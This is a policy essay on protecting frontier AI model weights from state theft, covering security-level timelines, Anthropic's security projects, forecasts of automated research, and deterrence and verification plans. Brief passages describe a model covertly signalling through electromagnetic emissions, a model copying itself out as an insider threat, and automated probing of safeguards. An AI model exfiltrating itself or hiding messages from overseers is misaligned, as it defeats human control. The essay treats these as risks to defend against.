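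The pilots would be useful before then. Nevo suggests using them as emergency sites for models that turn out to be critical after training.

Nevo says that developing the option to adopt SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to adopt it yet. But the work takes up the time of security engineers, who are scarce, as Anthropic's experience shows.

### Anthropic's moonshots

In February 2026 Anthropic listed possible "moonshot" security projects, and by April it had chosen two. One was to work out what the company's research would look like under extreme security, starting with an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its old targets, gives 15 May as the original deadline for that first phase. In early May Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September so that the people involved could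 work on general hardening.

A phase planned for about six weeks therefore took six months. Anthropic's reason was sensible, as the hardening would improve safety sooner. But the delay shows that preparation for SL5 competes with more urgent work for the same people's time, and the urgent work tends to come first.

By October, Anthropic had a prototype, which left out physical security, and an inventory of the controls it would need. It had begun to use some of those controls, but its update doesn't estimate the cost or time needed to finish. The company also plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had earlier doubted isolated networks, but it may now think that isolation is practical for running finished models, even if it is not for research. Nevo's pilots would also start with running finished models.

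The ideas Anthropic did not choose include a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development, a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk jobs, and extra protection for its most valuable algorithmic secrets. The company may be doing some of this outside the moonshots. If it is not, it has made less progress on chips and staff than on isolated networks.

### When automated research might arrive

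OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Independent forecasts have changed a lot in 2026, especially those of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates only slightly. At that point Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

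By 10 November all the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this the forecasters calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected.

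METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters' 1.7 is about 2 to the power of 0.8, and the same calculation with 1.3 gives about 1.2. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year, a range that includes 1.2. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, the best evidence for 2027 mostly disappears.

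Other commentators are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, which would put the scenario's move from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

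Naam makes the strongest case for a slower schedule in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that it handles much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, while METR's estimate comes entirely from Anthropic. Both could be right, because AI might greatly speed up research by doing many short tasks, even if it cannot do long ones alone.

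### Fast and slow cases

Protection has to be in place when the critical training run starts, which the table assumes is six months before the automated researcher arrives. The table also assumes that SL4 takes until January 2028 or January 2029, and that the option of SL5 is ready at the beginning of 2028 or the end of 2029 and takes six more months to switch on. In the fast case, the automated researcher arrives in the middle of 2027. Naam gives no date, so the slow case uses January 2032 as an illustration for readers who find him persuasive.

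| Automated researcher arrives | Critical run starts | SL4 by Jan 2028 | SL4 by Jan 2029 | SL5 by July 2028 | SL5 by July 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 (fast case) | Jan 2027 | 12 months late | 24 months late | 18 months late | 42 months late |
| March 2028 (OpenAI's target) | Sept 2027 | 4 months late | 16 months late | 10 months late | 34 months late |
| Jan 2029 (Kokotajlo's August median) | July 2028 | 6 months early | 6 months late | On time | 24 months late |
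| Jan 2032 (slow case) | July 2031 | 42 months early | 30 months early | 36 months early | 12 months early |

The date of automated research matters most across the whole table. Moving from the fast case to the slow one changes every result by 54 months, while the choice of SL5 schedule changes it by 24. But the first three rows differ by only 18 months, so if automated research is confidently expected by the beginning of 2029, the SL5 schedule matters more. The switch-on time matters much less, since cutting it from six months to three saves only three months.

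In the fast case, a developer that delayed its critical run until it had even SL4 security would wait at least a year, which is longer than the American lead over China. With OpenAI's date, a developer could wait four months for the earlier SL4 date and keep part of its lead, but waiting for even the earlier SL5 date would take ten months.

When the industry needs SL4 can depend more on the choice of threshold than on the forecast. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. By that test, the industry needs SL4 now and is one to two years late, even if a superhuman AI researcher is a decade away.

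Thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when events take longer. For security, that means doing the quick work now and also starting the slow projects, such as new buildings and chips. In the fast case, these would arrive too late for the critical run, but they would still help if governments or companies slowed development down. If events take longer, each month of delay in starting them will probably delay SL5 by a month.

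### Why the target moves

RAND defined its levels by what attackers could do in 2024, and AI systems such as OpenAI's Astra can now give weaker attackers abilities that only stronger ones used to have. Chinese developers are working on similar systems. A model from the Chinese company Z.AI carried out complex cyberattacks in simulations, according to a report by the security firm Irregular that Mint's *AI national security threat* cites via Reuters.

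A company that reaches SL3 in 2027 by following the 2024 benchmarks may therefore be protected only against attackers who would have counted as OC2 when RAND wrote them. Top state attackers probably gain less, because they already had large stocks of unknown flaws, but they could still attack more targets at once.

Defenders can search their own code with the same tools, but attackers need to find only one flaw that the defenders missed. Suppose a system has 20 exploitable flaws and the company's AI has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each. It then has a 36 per cent chance of finding them all (0.95^20), compared with 77 per cent if there are five flaws. Using less software near the weights therefore makes AI much more useful to defenders. Nevo notes that leading AI companies can have billions of lines of code. He wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build on its programme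 for automatically translating old code into a safer programming language, and to fund mathematical proofs that critical software behaves as designed.

Anthropic has some evidence that AI can find weaknesses in safeguards better and faster than human testers. It compared an automated system with participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who get round its biological weapons safeguards. Across eight questions and three versions of the safeguards, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the programme took weeks to months. These tests were about misuse, so they don't show that AI can protect model weights.

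Fixing the weaknesses is slower. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate them, get approval and coordinate changes to critical systems. He also reports that the share of companies using AI in their cybersecurity rose from 17 per cent in May 2023 to 55 per cent in August 2024, which suggests that buying the tools isn't the obstacle for defenders.

AI does less to weaken physical measures such as a slow link for outgoing data, but it might find ways round them. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced model could secretly send messages by varying a computer's electromagnetic signals, which is one reason they want shielded racks as well as shielded buildings. They treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat, and expect the defences against it to overlap substantially with those against states.

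### What the government could supply

A company can buy buildings and hire engineers, but it cannot check its staff against government records. Nevo suggests that agencies develop screening for AI staff and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for any special legal powers this would need.

Intelligence agencies also know which states are trying to steal models and how. Nevo wants them to send companies regular and emergency warnings, and to speed up security clearances for the people who would receive them. He also wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with unknown software flaws, break-ins and deception. He argues that commercial testers cannot imitate a top state attacker.

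The government has done the most on standards. NIST responded to the 2025 AI Action Plan with its draft analysis, and in July 2026 it held a two-day workshop. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened it. The agenda (NIST, 2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 overlay and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A member of the SL5 Task Force presented a version of the intelligence agencies' building rules adapted for AI data centres.

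NIST's draft is voluntary, but a law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), notes that the government has often written NIST publications into its contracts. Federal contractors already have to follow SP 800-53, the catalogue the SL5 Standard builds on. So the government could require higher security from the AI companies that sell to it, without passing a new law. A new law looks less likely, since President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation at the United Nations in September, according to Mint.

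The September 2026 warning about distillation shows that agencies can share detailed intelligence about Chinese AI companies. But the distillation campaign used the targeted companies' ordinary products, so the warning does little to help them catch a spy or a hacker looking for weights.

Standards and warnings do not give a developer cleared staff or a secure site. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) argues that Washington must take responsibility for the leading developers' security and stop treating it as a private business decision.

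A site may be the most useful thing the government could offer soon. If a feasibility study took six months and a small pilot a year, a project that began in January 2027 would be ready in July 2028. That is no sooner than the Task Force's earliest date for SL5, and 18 months too late in the fast case. Converting a secure building that the defence or energy department owns might save several months, because it would already have fences, guards and some of the shielding.

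## Costs of secrecy and plans that need less of it

Strong security requires money and buildings, and its extra approvals, locked rooms and smaller teams slow researchers' work. These delays use up part of the lead that security is meant to protect. Harris and Harris want far stricter security than developers have now, but they write that falling behind China because of American security rules would be just as bad as falling behind because of theft.

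### When security pays for itself

Suppose a developer is seven months ahead, a theft would erase its lead, and the chance of a theft is 50 per cent with ordinary security and 10 per cent with strong security. These figures are invented, though they roughly fit the estimate from Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert. With ordinary security, the developer keeps an expected 3.5 months of its lead (7 × 0.5). If strong security slows it by c months, it keeps an expected (7 − c) × 0.9 months. Strong security is the better choice if c is below about 3.1.

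A 10 per cent slowdown sets the project back 2.4 months if the strict rules last two years, but only 0.6 months if they last six months. The table gives the expected lead with strong security, compared with 3.5 months without it.

| Slowdown | Strict rules for 24 months | Strict rules for 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 months | 5.8 months |
| 20% | 2.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 30% | None | 4.7 months |

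Security breaks even at a slowdown of about 13 per cent over two years, or 52 per cent over six months. A developer therefore does best to prepare the buildings, chips and vetting early, which slows research very little, and to impose the strict rules shortly before the critical training run. But six months of strict rules protect only the newest weights, because spies would have had the previous year and a half to collect methods.

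Protecting methods is less worthwhile than protecting weights. By the earlier estimate, a paused leader would lose about five months of its seven-month lead if its methods were stolen. With the same chances of theft, protecting them is worthwhile only if it delays the leader by less than two months, a slowdown of about 8 per cent over two years. Researchers also need the methods for their work, so rules that protect methods probably slow them more than rules that protect weights do.

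Nobody knows how much extreme security would slow research. Anthropic prototyped working under it mostly to find out. If Szilard was right that compartmentalization delayed the American atomic bomb by 18 months, that delay was about as long as the Department of Energy's minimum estimate of the time spying saved the Soviet Union.

Tightening security disadvantages a company more if its competitors don't do the same. A company one month ahead of an American competitor would lose its lead in ten months if it accepted a 10 per cent slowdown that the competitor avoided. A government rule covering every leading developer would remove this problem, though not the slowdown relative to China.

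Strict rules have a drawback during a pause too, because they slow the safety work. If they slow research by 20 per cent, a seven-month pause produces only 5.6 months' worth of results.

Harris and Harris think better tools could reduce the slowdown that security causes. They want private companies to build software that makes high-security research less awkward, with government subsidies if necessary. In 2025 they thought workable prototypes were possible within 12 months, but they kept the details for private briefings, so outsiders can't judge whether this is realistic.

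Other measures are cheap if a company takes them early. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, a 2025 podcast interview with the two researchers, Edouard Harris gives the example of leaving a few feet between the computer racks and the walls, so that people outside cannot pick up the machines' electromagnetic signals. This costs little in a new building, but in an existing one the owner might have to knock down walls.

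### What else secrecy costs

Secrecy makes outside checks harder. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two security flaws at the company. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. He said that security staff and managers knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months. Nobody outside can confirm his account, but the public knows of it only because he spoke out. Rules strict enough to stop spies could also stop employees from disclosing such flaws.

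The usual reply is that a company can keep secrets from rivals without keeping them from inspectors. Harris and Harris want technical staff, including whistleblowers, to be able to talk to the government without going through executives. Any inspector might leak, but a company can reduce the damage by letting inspectors test the model without showing them how it was made.

Secrecy also makes safety findings harder to share. If a company discovers that a common training method makes models deceive their developers, it should want every developer to know, including Chinese ones. But the warning may be useless without training details that the company wants to keep secret. Harris and Harris want the government to quickly declassify information that would help companies with security. A similar process could release safety findings unless somebody shows that releasing them would give away a valuable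 method. This would still leave hard cases, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

If every developer hides its progress, none of them can tell who is ahead, and a leader that doesn't know it is ahead has no reason to slow down. Developers could avoid this by letting outsiders test their unreleased models and publishing the scores, while keeping their methods secret.

Excluding foreign researchers could do more harm than all the approvals and locked rooms. A senior researcher at a leading American developer told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that removing researchers who could not get a clearance would drive them abroad and damage the American AI industry. During the Cold War, the United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace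 engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

Harris and Harris take the risk of spying seriously because, they say, the Chinese state pressures people, including some American citizens, through their relatives in China. They would still recruit abroad. They propose expanding the Limited Access Authorization, which helps American national laboratories employ foreigners, and replacing the ordinary clearance process with faster private checks that use more sources. These checks can find a person's family and financial ties, but they can't show whether that person would give in to pressure.

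Close monitoring is another alternative to exclusion. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, suggested that staff might have to live on site and have their calls monitored. He objected that this would make the United States more like China. Edouard Harris replied that Manhattan Project staff had agreed to let censors read their mail. He added that Klaus Fuchs stole the secrets anyway, which is a reason to doubt that monitoring is worth its drawbacks.

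Finally, secrecy gives more power to the few people who have access. If only a few dozen people know what a system can do, legislators and courts cannot tell whether anyone is misusing it. Harris and Harris propose a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no person or small group could use a superintelligence unchecked. They would limit the government to broad supervision and to monitoring the project's security, its control of the AI and its chain of command. Most of the specialists they asked, including some government officials, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day.

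A chain of command works only if the people in it can refuse an order and outsiders can find out when they do. Nuclear weapons need crews to launch them, but an AI system could do much of the work by itself, so fewer people would be able to refuse. Secrecy is therefore more dangerous in a superintelligence project than in a nuclear one, and the proposal does not fully solve this problem.

### Deterrence by sabotage

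Some plans don't rely on a lead. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think that no major power will let another get far ahead. A country that built a superintelligence would have its rivals at its mercy if it kept control, and would endanger everyone if it didn't. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and any government that understood this would be reluctant to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

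Sabotage could start with insiders and hackers quietly spoiling a training run. A state could then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, in the extreme case, to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues place the theft of model weights on the same scale of escalation, one step above ordinary espionage.

The plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues gains time for safety work because states fear having their projects sabotaged, so nobody has to keep a lead. It requires that rivals can see and disrupt one another's projects, and that both sides know this. The researchers advise against putting data centres underground, which they think would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. They would like states to reach an understanding not to build such defences, modelled on the 1972 treaty in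 which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. They also want data centres to be far from cities, and inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from projects that threaten other states.

They consider security against a superpower implausible. It could take years, would drive away much of a country's foreign talent, and in their view would still not work. They want enough security to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who might release a model out of conviction. The plan therefore needs roughly SL3, which the leading developers have perhaps a 40 per cent chance of meeting for their weights, and some of them probably fall short.

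Proposed security measures include limiting access to the weights, closing the blinds during internal presentations and sharing intelligence about threats. A company could also announce that it has hidden backdoors in its weights, truthfully or not, to make a thief afraid to use them. The proposals also include an international ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists.

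A company probably cannot be secure against terrorists but open to states. Edouard Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that groups working for a state often have almost all of its techniques, so a barrier that stops them has to stop the state too. His argument is strong for groups that a state trains and funds, but weaker for independent terrorists and employees with a grievance.

Strong protection for weights may also be more compatible with deterrence than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. An SL5 data centre could keep out hackers and still be defenceless against a missile. A rival state needs to know the project's purpose and progress, and inspections could show both without giving away the weights. But if hackers could not get in, the rival could stop the project only by force, which would make a crisis more dangerous.

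Visibility is the harder condition to meet. Jeremie Harris said in the same interview that the American ability to monitor Chinese AI projects was "really terrible", and that training spread over many sites would be harder to spot from satellites. A state that can't see its rival's project can't threaten it at the right moment. If automated research went from a useful assistant to superintelligence within a few months, the rival would have only those months to notice, decide and act. A covert attack also looks much like an ordinary failed training run, which makes it less likely to start a war but less useful as a warning.

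Theft would weaken deterrence too. Once a second state has a copy of the weights, sabotaging the original developer no longer removes the danger.

### Security backed by retaliation

Harris and Harris agree that sabotage matters, but want it combined with strong security. They write that nobody can build perfect defenses and develop superintelligence behind them. Their proposed project would have an offensive counterintelligence team that hunted for spies and disrupted rival projects from the start. They admit this risks escalation, but expect a superintelligence project to provoke retaliation anyway.

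Security has a more limited role in this plan. Edouard Harris says on The Cognitive Revolution that the defences should force an attacker to use so many people and resources that the United States would notice and could threaten to retaliate. He gives the example of a cruise missile, which a data centre cannot stop but whose origin would be obvious.

Theft is harder to deter than a missile attack because the victim may never notice it. If a state expects to gain G from a theft that is sure to succeed, and the victim has a chance d of noticing the theft and identifying the thief, the threat of punishment works only if the punishment is worse than G ÷ d. When that chance is 80 per cent, the thief's loss must exceed 1.25 times its gain, and when it is 20 per cent, the loss must exceed five times the gain. A government that believed the stolen model would decide its future might accept almost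 any punishment short of war.

Large operations can also stay hidden, as the SolarWinds attack did for more than a year. The plan works better for weights, whose theft may take a big operation, than for methods that one researcher can pass on in a conversation.

A plan that needs less secrecy still needs physical protection and security against every kind of attacker. Harris and Harris report that attackers could put some multi-billion-dollar sites out of action for six months on a $20,000 budget, and that the fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. They add that sabotage can lead to theft, because a developer that loses its secure site may move its work to a less secure one. A developer that isn't racing can wait for repairs, since it can easily keep a safe copy of its weights.

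### Verification in place of secrecy

Under an international agreement, states would check that nobody was building forbidden systems. Stealing a model would then matter less, because the thief couldn't openly use it to overtake the others. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would hold, because armed forces want many of the abilities it would forbid and an unverifiable treaty would leave each side fearing the other's secret work.

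They do propose some verification tools. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips, require owners to report every resale and send inspectors to check that the chips are where they should be. A chip could also estimate which country it is in from how long signals take to reach it. Tracking chips limits what a thief can do with stolen weights. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect code and commands at data centres and report only whether the owner was keeping to the rules. Each side would then have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the AI inspector.

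Harris and Harris wrote in April 2025 that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They pointed to Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles and to China's refusal to discuss its nuclear build-up. They would accept monitoring and shutdown devices inside chips if these did not depend on trust, but thought such devices were years away. Edouard Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that his contacts doubted a sealed enclosure could protect a chip from a state that had full control of it. He would still spend a few billion dollars on the research, because success would be worth so much. Labenz read their report as a warning against a national superintelligence project and preferred to try cooperation, even if it was unlikely to work.

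Members of an agreement would still need to keep secrets from everyone outside it. Greenblatt's Plan A lasts ten years, and at a yearly theft risk of 10 per cent the weights would have only a 35 per cent chance of staying secret that long. A 90 per cent chance would require a yearly risk of about 1 per cent. The attackers would be weaker than in a race, since the strongest states would be members, but the defence would have to hold for much longer. Members would also have to protect the monitoring equipment from sabotage and watch for theft by other members.

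### Whether leaks slow a race

Some people think better security could make a race worse. *Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much by paying to train one. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build artificial general intelligence could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a huge reason to race. Each improvement in security moves the world towards the second case.

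OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the stated aim of building such a system, even though security was already too weak to stop states, which the post presents as a problem for this argument. Investors may have underestimated the risk of theft. But a company can still sell its model after a theft. If a model costs $10 billion to build and the company expects to earn $12 billion from customers even after a theft, it will build the model even if theft is certain.

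The argument is stronger for governments that want dominance, because theft takes away what they are racing for, which is also why *Against racing to AGI* counts theft as a reason not to race. But this will hold a government back only if it expects the theft. American officials did not expect anyone to steal the atomic bomb's secrets.

Leaks can also make a race more reckless, because a leader that sees a rival catching up may skip precautions. Better security makes winning more valuable, but it also gives the leader time to be careful. It probably helps if the leader has committed to pausing, but if the leader would use any lead to go faster, it may only make the race more attractive to everyone else. The post also leaves out misuse, and its author accepts that the case for security is much stronger for people who worry mainly about that. Leaving models easy to steal would be a very dangerous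 way to discourage a race, because criminals and terrorists could steal them too.

### Waiting until a model can be protected

A developer could assume that a rival will steal whatever it builds, and put off building any model whose theft would be too dangerous. This goes further than METR's advice to secure weights before developing anything more powerful, because the developer would also have to wait if security never became good enough.

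How much of its lead a developer loses by waiting for better security depends on what the rival does in the meantime. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the lead is seven months and the yearly chance of theft is 55 per cent with SL4 security. Suppose also that better security would cut that chance to 10 per cent. If the developer builds the model now and uses its lead over about a year, it can expect to keep 3.2 months (7 × 0.45). If it waits D months for the better security while the rival keeps working, it can expect to keep (7 − D) × 0.9. Waiting therefore preserves more of the lead if it takes less than three and a half months. In the earlier schedules, the developer would wait ten months for SL5 even in the faster case, if automated research arrived on OpenAI's date.

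That sum assumes that the rival advances at full speed while the leader waits. A rival that depends on leaks and on copying American models would slow down too. If it advanced at half speed, the developer could wait seven months. The calculation also measures a model's value only by the lead it gives. If the model would be disastrous in a rival's hands, a longer wait could be worth losing the entire lead.

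Harris and Harris think better intelligence about Chinese projects could preserve the option of not building superintelligence if nobody seems able to control it. A leader that has to guess at its rivals' progress will be tempted to build, even when they are far enough behind that it could wait.

The developer still needs enough security to keep its existing models from criminals and terrorists, and to keep a rival from using its methods to build the postponed model first. Other companies would also have to wait, because if one of them trained a similar model with SL3 security, a rival state could steal it.
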